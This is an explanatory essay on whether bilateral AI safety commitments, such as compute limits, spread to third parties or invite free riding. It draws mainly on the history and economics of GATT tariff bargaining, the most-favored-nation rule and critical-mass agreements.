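# Do bilateral AI safety commitments spread to third parties or invite free riding?

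## How can a deal between two parties become a rule for many?

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety commitment is a promise by a state or a company to test, disclose, limit or delay AI systems in order to reduce harm. Two parties can exchange such promises without consulting anyone else, but the promises also affect others. Suppose the United States and China agreed that for two years neither would train an AI model with more than a certain amount of computing power. People everywhere would face less risk from the models the two countries held back, but laboratories elsewhere would have two years to catch up.

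A third state with a strong AI industry could then accept the same limit, either by joining the agreement or by writing the same terms into its own law. Or it could go on training larger models while the two leaders kept to the limit. If it got far enough ahead, Washington or Beijing might decide that the limit put them at too great a disadvantage and abandon it. If the third state's laboratories were still far below the limit, the agreement might not change its behavior.

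An outsider is a state or company affected by a deal it is not party to. A deal spreads when outsiders take on its obligations, by joining it or by adopting the same terms. Outsiders free ride when they benefit from others' commitments while making none. A deal erodes when it loses its value, or its parties stop complying, because of what outsiders do. One deal can produce several of these outcomes, since one outsider may join while another free rides, and enough free riding can erode the deal. A deal may also have no effect on outsiders.

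One of the two parties may be a company. For instance, a company may promise a government that government testers can examine each new model before its release. The outsiders are then mainly rival companies, many of them domestic, and the government can pass a law that holds the domestic ones to the same terms. The United States and China could press or pay a third state to accept their limit, but no state can legislate for another.

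Trade negotiators have faced this problem since the eighteenth century. They often bargain in pairs over tariffs, which are taxes on imports, and these deals also affect exporters in third countries. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty concluded by 23 governments in 1947 and taken over by the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, governments turned thousands of two-party bargains into obligations toward all members. No published work seems to have applied the theory of these bargains to AI safety, so any lesson drawn from tariffs for AI is an inference rather than a finding.

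### Public goods and excludable benefits

An outsider can free ride only on a benefit that nobody withholds from it, and some benefits cannot be withheld. If one household pays for a street lamp, neighbors who paid nothing can also walk home by its light, and their use leaves no less light for others. Economists call such a benefit a public good. Each household would prefer that another one pay, so the street may stay dark even though everyone would gladly have paid a share.

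A swimming club has a gate to keep out people who do not pay the subscription. Swimming there is an excludable benefit, one that its providers can withhold from those who do not join, so the club can collect its money much more easily than the household with the lamp.

A country can limit a lower tariff to chosen partners, because customs officers can charge different rates on identical goods depending on where they come from. Governments that accept the most-favored-nation (MFN) rule give up this option and agree to give every member the best treatment they give to any one. An AI limit would probably combine benefits that the parties can withhold from outsiders with benefits they can't, though this is inference. If the limit makes a cross-border disaster less likely, outsiders are safer even without a clause that includes them, and the parties could not withhold that safety. They could withhold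 access to advanced chips, their markets or their test results.

### One tariff cut, from request to renegotiation

Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2018), in *Quantitative Analysis of Multi-Party Tariff Negotiations*, explain why governments did not negotiate all their tariffs in a single bargain. When a country changes a tariff, foreign exporters bear part of the effect, so the change generally affects all its trading partners. Even for the original 23 members, a bargain among all of them over every tariff would have been very hard. Separate bilateral bargains are easier, but each has externalities, which are good or bad effects on those outside the bargain. Under the GATT, governments held many bilateral bargains at the same time, with common rules about who negotiates with whom and who the agreed tariffs apply to. They relied on this method in the first five rounds of GATT talks and used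 it alongside others in the next three.

In a hypothetical case, Arden imports $10 million worth of bicycles a year and charges a 22 percent duty. *The GATT's Starting Point* (Bown and Irwin, 2015) found that tariffs averaged about that much on the eve of the 1947 negotiations, rather than the unverified 40 percent usually cited before. Belmark supplies 60 percent of the bicycles, Corland 25 percent and Dunmere 15 percent. All four countries belong to the GATT.

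#### Request and offer

Arden negotiates its bicycle tariff with Belmark because Belmark sells it the most bicycles. This follows the principal supplier rule, the GATT practice of negotiating a tariff with the largest exporters of the product. If Arden bargained with Dunmere instead, 85 percent of its bicycle imports would come from countries that had made no concessions for the lower duty, and Dunmere would be unlikely to offer concessions that reflected the whole benefit. The rule therefore matches concessions to benefits as closely as one bilateral deal can. Santana (2017), in *70th Anniversary of the GATT*, notes from the official records that negotiators in 1947 also counted countries that were likely to become the main exporters once their industries recovered from the war.

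Each side prepares two lists of concessions, one of what it wants the other side to give up and one of what it would give up itself. The U.S. Tariff Commission's *Operation of the Trade Agreements Program* (1949) describes how the United States prepared its lists. The government published every item on which it might cut a duty, held public hearings, and could make concessions only on published items. An interdepartmental committee for each partner country then drafted the requests and offers, a higher committee reviewed them, and the President approved them. Foreign governments published no such lists, so the Americans knew less about what the other side might concede than the other side knew about them.

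Belmark asks Arden for a bicycle duty of 8 percent. Arden offers 16, and they settle on 12. In return, Belmark cuts its duty on Arden's woollen cloth from 20 percent to 10. Negotiators call this balance between concessions given and received reciprocity. They looked for it across a country's whole package as well as within each pair of countries. Bagwell and colleagues note that at the end of the early rounds, governments could adjust their offers if the total seemed lopsided.

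#### The bound rate

Arden now writes "12 percent" beside "bicycles" in its schedule, the list of tariff promises that each member attaches to the treaty. *The Text of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (GATT, 1986) makes this figure a ceiling under Article II, so Arden may charge 10 percent but not 13. Arden also may not change how it values goods at customs to take back part of what it gave, and under Article III it may not put a special internal tax on foreign bicycles.

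According to Santana, the negotiators wanted these side rules because they knew a government could keep a tariff promise and still defeat its purpose by other means, but they had no time to draft a code of their own. They borrowed one from the charter of the International Trade Organization, a larger body that the same governments were planning but never created.

A country could also make a concession without cutting its duties. Article XXVIII bis, a later addition to the treaty, treats a promise never to raise a low duty as equal in value, in principle, to reducing a high one. This suggests that, if AI negotiators took the same view, a state whose laboratories already stayed below a limit could join by promising to remain there, without having to cut back.

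#### Extension to everyone

Article I requires a member that grants any advantage to a product of one country to grant it "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product of every other member. Corland and Dunmere took no part in the talks, but their bicycles enter Arden at 12 percent from the same day as Belmark's. If the quantities traded stayed the same, the cut would have the following effects.

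| Supplier | Yearly sales to Arden | Duty at 22% | Duty at 12% | Saving | What it gave Arden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belmark | $6.0 million | $1.32 million | $0.72 million | $0.60 million | Lower duty on woollen cloth |
| Corland | $2.5 million | $0.55 million | $0.30 million | $0.25 million | Nothing |
| Dunmere | $1.5 million | $0.33 million | $0.18 million | $0.15 million | Nothing |

Two fifths of the saving goes to countries that gave nothing in return. In *Do countries free ride on MFN?*, Ludema and Mayda (2009) describe two ways this can do harm. Countries may stay out of a negotiation in the hope that others will make the concessions needed to secure a tariff cut. Those that do negotiate may settle for a smaller cut than would be best for all, since part of the benefit goes to others. Using American tariff data, they find that the problem also occurs in practice.

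The Geneva agreement went further than a most-favored-nation clause in one respect. According to the U.S. Tariff Commission, each signatory had its own right to every concession in every schedule. Dunmere does not have to argue that Arden treated Belmark better, because Arden has promised Dunmere the 12 percent directly. In the older bilateral treaties, a country made the promise only to its partner, and a third country's claim depended on another treaty or on the importer's own law.

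#### Renegotiation

Some years later, Arden's bicycle makers are losing sales, and the government wants to raise the duty to 18 percent. Article XXVIII, as signed in 1947, allowed a member to reopen a concession from January 1951 onward. The member had to seek agreement with the country that first negotiated the concession, here Belmark, and consult others with a substantial interest. Belmark might accept compensation, such as a lower duty on its glassware, and that cut would also extend to every member.

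If the talks fail, Arden may raise the duty anyway. Belmark may then withdraw concessions of roughly equal value, for instance by raising its duty on woollen cloth again. Since the MFN rule still applies, the higher duty falls on cloth from all members, including those that never sold bicycles. This suggests that third parties would suffer similarly if a state resumed training large models and its partner did the same in reply, because the risk would return for them too.

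The later text, which the GATT printed in 1986, allows such changes at three-year intervals from 1958 and gives a larger role to whoever sells the most. Suppose Corland has overtaken Belmark in the bicycle trade. Arden must now seek Corland's agreement as well, although Corland gave nothing for the original cut. A free rider can therefore gain a claim to compensation. But Corland has weaker means of enforcing its claim than Belmark does. The text lets a dissatisfied country withdraw concessions that it "initially negotiated" with Arden, and a country that never bargained with Arden would seem to have none to withdraw.

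### Geneva, 1947

Governments first used this procedure on a large scale in Geneva between April and October 1947. The meeting produced a legal framework for trade policy and many bilateral tariff agreements, whose benefits the unconditional MFN clause extended to the other parties (Irwin, Mavroidis and Sykes 2011, *Introduction*). The negotiators agreed on 45,000 tariff concessions affecting $10 billion of trade, about a fifth of the world's total, according to the WTO's *The GATT years*.

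The 23 countries formed 19 negotiating units by the end, because customs unions bargained as one. The U.S. Tariff Commission estimated that almost 200 bilateral agreements would have resulted if every unit had reached agreement with every other. The actual number was much smaller because many countries, especially the small ones, saw no point in bargaining where they traded little. Canada negotiated with seven of the others, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*. The United States negotiated with all 22 and sent 85 officials. According to a United Nations press release that Santana quotes, there were nearly 1,000 scheduled meetings in a little over six months and about 760 delegates and staff, some of whom were working on the trade organization's charter.

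According to the U.S. Tariff Commission, the pairs of countries negotiated at the same time mainly because a country's willingness to cut its tariffs generally depended on what others would do, so each could offer more if it saw the rest doing the same. Simultaneous talks also let a country make two interested partners compete for the same concession. The drawback, the Commission noted, was that the success of each pair's talks might come to depend on the success of all the talks.

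The American negotiators wanted the MFN rule to abolish the imperial preferences, the lower tariffs that Britain and the Commonwealth countries gave one another. The British refused, fearing a trade deficit their postwar economy could not withstand. Santana, who follows the work of the historian Thomas Zeiler, recounts that by August the chief American trade official, Will Clayton, was advising Washington to drop Britain and make a deal with the others. Officials concerned with national security overruled him. With the Cold War beginning, they preferred a limited agreement to a public break with an ally, and the British negotiator, Stafford Cripps, had guessed they would. Article I therefore contains a general rule followed by a list of exceptions, which let members keep their existing preferences but not widen them. Eleven of the 20 tariff schedules listed preferential rates next to the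 general ones.

That episode suggests that the rule for many did not grow only out of deals between two parties. The most powerful participant wanted the same treatment for everyone, a partner it needed to keep wanted an exception, and considerations outside trade decided the outcome. A similar dispute over allies is easy to imagine in an AI agreement, but the trade record doesn't show how it would end.

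Signatories also had to put their own tariff cuts into effect to receive the full benefits. Only eight governments, including the United States, undertook to apply the agreement provisionally from January 1, 1948. In its proclamation, the United States withheld the concessions of main interest to signatories that had not yet made their cuts effective. Article XXVII allowed this for concessions first negotiated with a government that had not become a party. Cuba soon announced that it would apply the agreement and received its share. On April 1, the U.S. Tariff Commission still counted 14 countries whose concessions the United States was withholding. Parties thus extended concessions to one another unconditionally, but a country in the original group became a party by delivering its own cuts. Countries outside the group had to negotiate the terms of their accession, or entry into the existing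 agreement, with its members.

### From "for the like price" to "unconditionally"

Before 1778, MFN clauses in European commercial treaties were unconditional. The first American commercial treaty, signed with France that year, made the clause conditional. Each side would receive any favor that the other gave to a third country, freely if the third country had received it freely, and on the same terms if the third country had given something in return. According to American Foreign Relations' *Reciprocity 1776 1830*, the French foreign minister, the Comte de Vergennes, added this condition. The Americans had hoped for something broader, but they adopted the French condition as their own doctrine for well over a century.

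John Jay, the US Secretary for Foreign Affairs, defended the conditional reading of MFN clauses against the Dutch in 1787. The Netherlands had an MFN clause with no express condition in its 1782 treaty, and objected to duties that still fell on goods arriving in Dutch ships. In a report to Congress that Ludema and Mayda quote, Jay replied that France had given a great deal in return for its privilege. He objected to what economists would later call free riding, arguing that it would be unjust for the Dutch to demand not "the like privileges for the like price, but without any price at all."

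Jay's remedy was the conditional MFN rule, which gives a country the best treatment only in return for an equivalent concession. Under it, Arden would keep charging 22 percent on Corland's bicycles until Corland offered something worth as much as Belmark's cut on cloth. This prevents free riding, but Arden has to negotiate separately with each supplier, agree with it on what counts as equivalent, and charge different rates on the same bicycle in the meantime.

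American practice showed those problems. The U.S. Tariff Commission concluded in 1949 that the conditional policy had caused friction instead of removing discrimination, and that it did not suit a country with a single list of duties for all countries. Bargaining was also slow and often fruitless. The Senate left most of the tariff treaties that presidents negotiated in the nineteenth century unratified. Congress tried threats in the Tariff Act of 1890, directing the President to put penalty duties on coffee, tea, hides, sugar and molasses from countries that treated American goods unequally. Ten governments made agreements to avoid the penalty. Colombia, Venezuela and Haiti did not meet American demands, and their goods were charged the penalty duties. In 1894 Congress put a duty back on sugar, and all the agreements lapsed.

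The United States gave up the conditional rule in 1923. In a circular to its diplomats, the U.S. State Department restated the old rule, under which a government with an MFN treaty could claim tariff cuts that a third country had obtained by reciprocal cuts only if it offered an equivalent. The change followed a campaign by William Culbertson of the Tariff Commission. President Warren Harding and his Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, were persuaded by the argument that the old rule had led to what American Foreign Relations' *Reciprocity 1922 1975* calls "discriminatory reciprocity". From then on American negotiators sought treaties in which each side gave the other whatever it gave anyone else, without asking for more in return. Congress had already authorized penalty duties in 1922 on countries that discriminated against American goods. By 1949 no president had used this power,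 though the Tariff Commission thought its existence might have deterred some countries.

Doenecke and Adamson stress in *Most-Favored-Nation Principle* that American policy remained openly protectionist until 1934 and that the new clause did nothing by itself to open trade. In 1930, while the unconditional policy was in force, Congress raised duties on more than 20,000 products. An MFN clause extends to other countries only the concessions the parties agree to make. By inference, an equal-treatment clause in an AI agreement would likewise extend only what the parties had agreed.

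The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of June 1934 combined the most-favored-nation clause with a program of tariff cuts. World trade had fallen by 30 percent in volume between 1929 and 1933, and American exports by almost half. President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for power to negotiate agreements without seeking its approval for each one. The Act let the President raise or lower any duty by up to 50 percent in return for foreign concessions, and applied the new rates to imports from all countries. The President could withhold those rates from countries that discriminated against American trade or worked against the purposes of the Act, and did so with Germany and, briefly, with Australia. Other countries could therefore benefit from the American cuts without making concessions, but could lose that benefit through such conduct. By analogy, a comparable AI arrangement would leave chip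 sales open to a state that did not join an agreed limit, as long as it did not undermine that limit.

The minority on the House Ways and Means Committee objected in 1934 that if the United States gave its concessions to everyone, buying more from a country would not ensure that the country bought more in return. In 1940 critics added that the practice was seriously harming a number of domestic industries. The committee's majority answered that the alternative was discrimination, which led to retaliation and trade wars. Neither side could prove its case from the trade figures. The Tariff Commission thought it very difficult to separate the program's effects from those of the Depression and the droughts of 1934 and 1936.

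The United States nevertheless found partners, concluding 32 agreements with 28 countries between 1934 and the Geneva conference. But by 1945 it had little left to offer, because it had already made the largest permitted cuts on more than 40 percent of dutiable imports, measured by 1939 trade, and smaller cuts on at least another 20 percent. Congress responded by letting the President halve duties again, this time from the rates in force on January 1, 1945, so a duty already cut in half could fall to a quarter of its original level. The American delegation went to Geneva with that authority.

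## How much free riding has the most-favored-nation rule caused?

Neither side in the congressional debates could measure free riding. As late as 2009, economists studying it had no public record of which countries had bargained over which products, or on what terms. Ludema and Mayda therefore used a theory to predict which exporters would choose to stay out of a negotiation, and then checked whether American tariffs were higher on the products where the theory predicted the most free riding.

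### Who joins a bargain that anyone may leave?

In the model, one country imports a product that several others export. All of them belong to the WTO, so the importer charges every exporter the same duty. The importer has a reason to keep the duty high even without pressure from its own producers, because a large buyer that taxes imports drives down the price foreign sellers receive. The exporters can compensate the importer for lowering the duty.

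Any country may withdraw from the talks. An exporter that withdraws pays nothing. If the importer withdraws, it receives nothing and sets the duty that suits it best. The remaining countries always agree on the duty that is best for them as a group, so they can't punish a country for leaving by keeping the duty high. Doing so would hurt them, and they would soon renegotiate.

Ludema had reached a more hopeful conclusion in 1991. In that model, a country that tries to free ride causes the talks to break down temporarily, and everyone takes part to avoid the delay. The disagreement is over whether negotiators can really walk away from a deal that would still benefit them. Ludema and Mayda point out that even in rounds open to all members, not every country bargains over every product, which is hard to reconcile with the 1991 result.

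Suppose Arden, the imaginary importer of bicycles, also buys clocks from seven countries. The largest supplies 40 percent of the clocks and the other six supply 10 percent each. Without an agreement, Arden would charge a 20 percent duty. Each percentage point of duty costs the seven exporters a combined $50,000 a year, divided in proportion to their sales. In the simplest version of the model, which leaves out domestic lobbies, the duty falls in proportion to the share of the market whose exporters take part in an agreement. It falls to 12 percent if exporters of 40 percent of the clocks take part, and to zero if all seven do.

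If the largest exporter negotiates alone and then walks out, the duty goes back from 12 percent to 20. Each of those eight points costs it $20,000, so it would pay up to $160,000 to keep the deal. Four of the small exporters together also supply 40 percent of the market, and they could bring the duty down to 12 percent without the largest one. But if one of them leaves, the duty rises only to 14 percent, because the other three are still negotiating. Each of those two points costs the country that left $5,000, so it would pay at most $10,000 to stay, and the four together would pay at most $40,000.

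An exporter's willingness to pay for a lower duty is roughly proportional to the square of its market share, because a larger exporter has more sales at stake and also makes more difference to the duty. One exporter with 40% of the market would therefore be willing to pay about four times as much as four exporters with 10% each would together (0.16 versus 0.04).

The cut from 20 percent to 12 costs Arden about $80,000, whoever pays for it. The first percentage point costs almost nothing, because 20 percent is Arden's best duty and a small change from it makes little difference. The eighth costs nearly $20,000. The same arithmetic gives the following results for other groups of exporters.

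| Exporters taking part | Share of market | Negotiated duty | Most they would pay | Cost of the cut to Arden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small | 40% | 12% | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| The large one | 40% | 12% | $160,000 | $80,000 |
| The large one and two small | 60% | 8% | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| The large one and three small | 70% | 6% | $190,000 | $245,000 |
| All seven | 100% | 0% | $220,000 | $500,000 |

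The large exporter can easily buy the cut to 12 percent, but the four small ones can't. Two small exporters can usefully join the large one, but a third would add only $10,000 to the payments and $65,000 to Arden's costs. The duty therefore stops at 8 percent, and four countries get that rate without paying, gaining $60,000 each. The large exporter gains $240,000 but pays $160,000 of it to Arden, so it keeps a third as much per clock sold as a free rider does.

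Exporters that together hold a given share of the market will offer the most concessions in total when they are few and large. This justifies the principal supplier rule, under which a country negotiates its duty on a product with the main exporters of that product. Ludema and Mayda prove that negotiating only with exporters above a certain size produces the lowest duty that voluntary bargaining can reach, or very close to it. GATT negotiators had adopted such a rule decades earlier. Their original guideline, from 1946, let several countries qualify as a group if together they supplied the principal part of a country's imports of the product. Smaller exporters can still free ride under the rule, but they would have offered the least anyway.

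### Can reciprocity take away the free ride?

The exporters in this model compensate Arden directly with goods. In the GATT, countries normally reciprocated with tariff cuts of their own, and the economists Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger argue that this can leave outsiders with no gain. Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2015) explain the argument in *Multilateral Trade Bargaining*, using a model of three countries and two goods.

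Arden's bicycle deal with Belmark illustrates this. Suppose Corland, which took no part in the deal, sells bicycles to Arden and buys Arden's woollen cloth. When Arden lowers its duty on bicycles, it buys more of them, so Corland can get a better price. But when Belmark lowers its duty on cloth, it buys more of it, so Corland has to pay more for cloth. If the deal raises each party's imports and exports by equal amounts, valued at the old prices, the two effects cancel. Corland sells as many bicycles as before, at the same price in terms of cloth. The saving in duty goes to Arden's consumers, who pay less for bicycles from every country.

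The cancellation depends on an exact balance between the two tariff cuts. Bagwell and Staiger's model also has only two goods, so every country that sells bicycles buys cloth. If Dunmere sold bicycles to Arden and bought no cloth from anyone, it would seem to gain. Bagwell and colleagues say that extending the model to many goods is unfinished work. They also acknowledge that if reciprocity removes the effects on outsiders, it isn't obvious why the GATT needed a principal supplier rule. They suggest that governments could not balance their concessions perfectly, and that the rule kept the remaining effects on outsiders small.

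Ludema and Mayda doubt that governments came close enough to this balance. Reaching it would take a great deal of information and instruments that governments rarely use, such as import subsidies and export taxes. They cite a survey by the economist J. Michael Finger and colleagues of delegations to the Uruguay Round, the GATT talks of 1986 to 1994. None of the delegations had tried to calculate the concessions it received from other countries, and the researchers' own calculations showed large imbalances. Another study found that the European Union cut tariffs more on products whose main suppliers had cut tariffs more on its exports. But both studies compared average tariff cuts, while Bagwell and Staiger's argument is about the volume of trade, so neither study tests it properly.

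### American tariffs after two rounds

If reciprocity or the fear of a breakdown had solved the free-rider problem, a product's tariff should not depend on whether it comes from two countries or twenty. To test this, Ludema and Mayda measured how concentrated the suppliers were with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. The index is near 0 when many small suppliers share a market and 1 when one supplier has it all. It is 0.22 for Arden's clocks and about 0.45 for its bicycles, which come from only three countries.

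They calculated the index for American imports in 75 manufacturing industries in 1993, the final and most important year of bargaining in the Uruguay Round. They then compared it with the average American tariff in each industry from 1995 to 1999, while the cuts agreed in that round took effect. The comparison controlled for the size of domestic production relative to imports, which affects the political demand for protection, and for the share of imports from Canada and Israel, which had free trade agreements with the United States.

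A 10-point rise in the index, such as from 0.20 to 0.30, went with a tariff 0.8 percentage points lower, a large difference given that the average tariff was 4.2 percent. When Ludema and Mayda put numbers into their model, all exporters took part once the index passed about 0.42. They estimate that American tariffs would have been about a third lower if every industry had reached that level, and they consider this figure conservative. The estimate compares actual tariffs with tariffs under full participation, not with tariffs in a world without the MFN rule.

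Their result could instead arise because tariffs change which countries sell to the United States, or because American politics influences both the tariffs and the index. Ludema and Mayda therefore repeated the test using only the part of the American index that they could predict from the Canadian one, since American politics should have little effect on who sells to Canada. They also tried predicting the index from the exporting countries' size, income, distance and rank in world exports. The estimated effects were slightly smaller, about 0.7 points, and the statistical evidence for them was weaker.

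Tariffs might also be lower where exporters are concentrated because a few large exporters find it easier to organize and lobby Washington. To check this, Ludema and Mayda used data for 1983, after the previous round of cuts, to compare tariffs with other barriers such as quotas and antidumping duties. Lobbyists oppose both kinds of barrier. But governments often apply quotas and antidumping duties to selected countries despite the MFN rule, so a concession on them need not benefit outsiders. Tariffs were again lower where exporters were more concentrated, while the other barriers were not. This counts against the lobbying explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the estimate for the other barriers was so imprecise that its margin of error includes both negative and positive effects.

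The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Ludema and Mayda divided American industry into 386 categories instead of 75, a 10-point rise in the index was associated with a tariff 0.3 to 0.4 points lower, about half the original figure. The estimate that tariffs would be a third lower comes from the broader categories. Free riding also explains only a modest part of why some tariffs are higher than others. In the 1983 data, exporter concentration accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in tariffs, beyond what domestic politics explained.

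The test also assumes that concentration leads exporters to take part in negotiations. Ludema and Mayda could not see who negotiated over each product, so they could only test this assumption together with the claim that exporters' participation lowers tariffs. Their model treats each product as a separate negotiation, although real negotiators traded concessions across products.

Older evidence supports the view that negotiators tried to limit the benefits to outsiders. In a 1979 study described by Ludema and Mayda, Finger examined American concessions in the first six GATT rounds, from 1947 to 1967. The countries taking part in each round consistently supplied a larger share of the goods on which the United States cut tariffs than of American imports as a whole. Finger concluded that the United States chose goods for which most of the benefit would go to participating countries. This measure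 misses free riding by countries that negotiated over some goods but not others, which may be the more common kind. In the Uruguay Round, every country had to take part in order to join the WTO, so only this kind remained.

### Free riding in other countries' tariffs

A country as large as the United States can push down the world price of many products by taxing imports. A small country usually can't, so it gains less from a high duty, and foreign exporters gain less when it cuts one. This difference allows a stricter test of the theory. If the theory is right, exporter concentration should matter most for products where the importing country has power over prices. *Do terms-of-trade effects matter for trade agreements?* (Ludema and Mayda, 2013) tested this on more than 30 WTO members and found strong support. It also estimated that WTO negotiations had brought these countries' average tariff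 22 to 27 percent below the level the countries would have chosen without negotiating.

Ludema and Mayda's 2011 draft of the study gives more detail, although its estimates differ somewhat from the published ones. It covers 36 members, counting the European Union as one. By its estimate, negotiators had achieved between 63 and 80 percent of the tariff cuts possible with full participation, and free riding had prevented the rest. On these figures, full participation would have lowered the average negotiated tariff by another 6 to 12 percent, far less than the estimate of one-third for the United States.

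Free riding limited tariff cuts more in richer countries, which had achieved 53 to 68 percent of their possible cuts, against 68 to 85 percent for developing countries. The gap arose because more exporters competed in rich countries' markets, where the average Herfindahl index for imports was 0.49, against 0.62 in developing countries. Full participation would have lowered rich countries' tariffs by very roughly a fifth to a third. The American estimate seems plausible for a large, rich importer but too high for the membership as a whole.

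The draft also compares footwear with scientific and other instruments. Importing countries had about the same power over prices in both industries, but the index was about 0.4 for footwear and 0.7 for instruments. Negotiators made much less progress on footwear. Domestic politics was probably part of the reason, since the model predicts that without negotiations the tariff would be 20 percent on footwear and 17 percent on instruments.

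Other economists have read the same kind of data differently. Beshkar and Lee (2017) argue in *How Do Terms-of-Trade Effects Matter for Trade Agreements?* that governments unsure of future political pressure want high tariff ceilings so that they can raise tariffs if needed. A high ceiling harms exporters more when the importing country has more power over prices, so negotiators should set lower ceilings in those cases. Free riding instead leaves higher tariffs where the importer has more power.

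Beshkar and Lee found the free-riding pattern only in industries where the country had charged the full ceiling since 1995. Where actual tariffs sometimes fell below the ceiling, importers with more power had lower ceilings. Beshkar and Lee also object to one of Ludema and Mayda's measures of that power, which is based on how much a product differs between sellers. Buyers are less likely to give up such products when the price rises, and governments may tax the products more for that reason alone. This objection does not apply to Ludema and Mayda's direct estimates of price effects, which gave similar results. Beshkar and Lee therefore narrow the range of tariffs in which free riding is visible, but they don't show that it is absent within that range.

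### The records from Torquay

Bagwell and colleagues studied the United States' negotiations in the GATT round at Torquay, England, in 1950 and 1951, using offers and counteroffers that the WTO later declassified. For each product, they examined whether the Americans made an offer and whether that offer became a final concession. If the MFN rule had discouraged the Americans, they should have held back on products from many small exporters, or on products that came largely from countries absent from Torquay. Bagwell and colleagues found no sign of a major free-rider problem, either in which offers the Americans made or in which offers became final concessions.

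After American talks with Britain broke down partway through the round, the United States became more likely to offer other countries tariff cuts on the goods it had been discussing with Britain. Those countries nevertheless withdrew some of their own offers to the United States. Bagwell and colleagues infer that they had expected to benefit from an American deal with Britain and had been offering something in return, rather than free riding.

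This was possible because negotiators balanced concessions across all their talks. Suppose country A wants something from B, B wants something from C, and C wants something from A. No pair can make a balanced deal, but all three can gain if each counts what it will receive indirectly. In the 2020 version of *Multilateral Trade Bargaining*, Bagwell and colleagues also report a lack of strategic behavior among the governments at Torquay. They suggest that MFN combined with this broader kind of reciprocity could explain it.

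The Torquay evidence is more direct than Ludema and Mayda's because it comes from actual offers. But it covers one country in one early round, and it concerns which products the United States offered more than how low its tariffs finally went, so free riding could still have made the cuts smaller. Bagwell and Staiger also found no evidence of MFN free riding in the tariffs of countries that had recently joined the WTO, according to Ludema and Mayda's 2010 draft. Ludema and Mayda suggest that such studies needed to allow for differences in importers' power over prices, particularly when many of the countries are small.

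### Did the free riders gain much?

A country that gave nothing in return for other members' tariff cuts might still have gained little from them. If free riding had brought large gains, membership should have greatly increased trade even for countries that seldom bargained. Researchers have looked for such an increase by comparing trade between pairs of countries before and after they joined, controlling for factors such as size and distance.

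Gowa and Kim (2005), in *An Exclusive Country Club*, studied trade before and after the Second World War, including the GATT years from 1950 to 1994. They found that the GATT's benefits were distributed much less evenly than most people assumed, and attributed this to how members bargained. They identified Britain, Canada, France, Germany and the United States as a "privileged group". These countries were among the large traders that the principal supplier rule brought into negotiations.

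Gowa and Kim also report the results that started this debate. The economist Andrew Rose found no significant effect of membership on trade in his main analysis, but an increase of about 16 percent when he compared each pair of countries with itself over time. When Gowa and Kim made the same comparison using Rose's data for 1950 to 1994, the increase was about 5 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. For trade between industrial countries, Rose's figures imply that membership raised trade by about 60 percent. An analysis by Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei implies an increase of about 38 percent for those countries, but its estimate across all members was negative.

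The average effect of membership on trade remains in dispute. *On the Heterogeneous Trade and Welfare Effects of GATT/WTO Membership*, a later study of manufacturing trade among 186 countries from 1980 to 2016, finds that membership raised trade substantially on average, but that the effect varied widely by country. Rose's finding of little overall effect is therefore weaker than it once appeared, while the finding that the gains were unequal has held up better.

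Free riding can help explain why small exporters gained so little. Ludema and Mayda's 2011 draft describes how an importer may refuse to negotiate over a product with many small suppliers. Each supplier knows that the others may offer concessions in return for a tariff cut, and the importer can't credibly threaten to reject them all. The importer may do better to keep the product off its list, which leaves the small exporters without a tariff cut. The draft finds that negotiators made the least progress in food, textiles and clothing, while machinery and transport equipment were among the industries with the largest cuts.

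The trade figures alone can't prove this explanation. Developing countries were formally exempt from reciprocity in the later GATT, so they could keep their own tariffs high, which would have held back their trade even if other countries had fully opened their markets. Both explanations suggest that refusing to make concessions was less profitable than it looked. A country that offers no concessions also has little influence on which products the others negotiate over.

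### Mountain cattle and critical mass

Negotiators could also reduce free riding by defining a product so narrowly that only their partner sold it. In a 1904 treaty, Germany lowered its duty on "large dapple mountain cattle or brown cattle" from Switzerland. The cattle had to come from a place at least 300 meters above sea level and spend at least a month each year grazing at 800 meters or higher. Any other country entitled to MFN treatment could get the lower rate if its cattle met the same conditions.

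The United States used the same technique. According to a history that Gowa and Kim cite, almost half of the 1,014 tariff reductions it agreed to between the wars involved reclassifying products. They see the later growth of the American tariff code, from 6,421 lines in 1963 to 10,175 in 2000, as part of the same effort. Reclassification reduces free riding because fewer outsiders receive the lower duty, but this also means the reductions spread less. The technique has become harder to use. Ludema and Mayda note that an international system of product categories now limits how far governments can tailor their definitions, and that most products on the American list have suppliers in several countries.

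Another solution is to have a deal take effect only if enough countries join. The Information Technology Agreement of 1996 abolished duties on computers, telephone equipment and related products. It was to take effect only if the participants accounted for about 90 percent of world trade in those products by April 1997. They met the condition and extended the tariff cuts to all WTO members, including those that had not joined. Trade negotiators call this a critical-mass agreement. The participants accept some free riding because the condition ensures that it will be small.

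A critical-mass condition can also raise the cost of staying out. Suppose Arden and its clock suppliers agree that duty cuts will take effect only if exporters of 90 percent of the clocks take part. The large exporter and five of the small ones join, and the duty falls to 2 percent. If one small exporter then withdrew, the whole deal would fail and the duty would return to 20 percent. That would cost the exporter 18 points at $5,000 each, or $90,000, compared with $10,000 without the condition. Together, the six participants would now be willing to pay up to $810,000 for a cut that costs Arden $405,000.

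This condition writes the threat of breakdown from Ludema's 1991 model into the agreement. The threat works only if countries believe it. Once a participant has withdrawn, the others would still gain from a smaller deal, so they may be tempted to waive the condition. The threat is also weaker when participation is well above the minimum. If the signers have 95 percent of the market, a country with 3 percent can leave without stopping the agreement, but one with 8 percent can't. The clock deal has room for exactly one free rider, and each of the six small exporters would like to be that one. An AI agreement could include a similar condition, though the parties would presumably first have to agree on what to count in place of trade.

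## What happens when outsiders are denied the benefits?

Suppose Arden breaks the MFN rule and gives its lower bicycle duty to Belmark alone. A $100 bicycle from Belmark now costs a shop in Arden $112, while the same bicycle from Corland still costs $122. Corland's makers would have to cut their price to about $92 to match that. They lose sales because the duty on their rival's goods has fallen, even though Arden has not raised the duty on theirs.

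The same bargain would have helped Corland under MFN, but discrimination turns that positive externality into a negative one. An excluded exporter has a strong reason to seek the same terms from Arden or look for another partner, whereas a free rider has little reason to join the talks. Deals may therefore spread faster under exclusion than under MFN, but each new deal harms the countries still outside and sometimes countries that already have deals.

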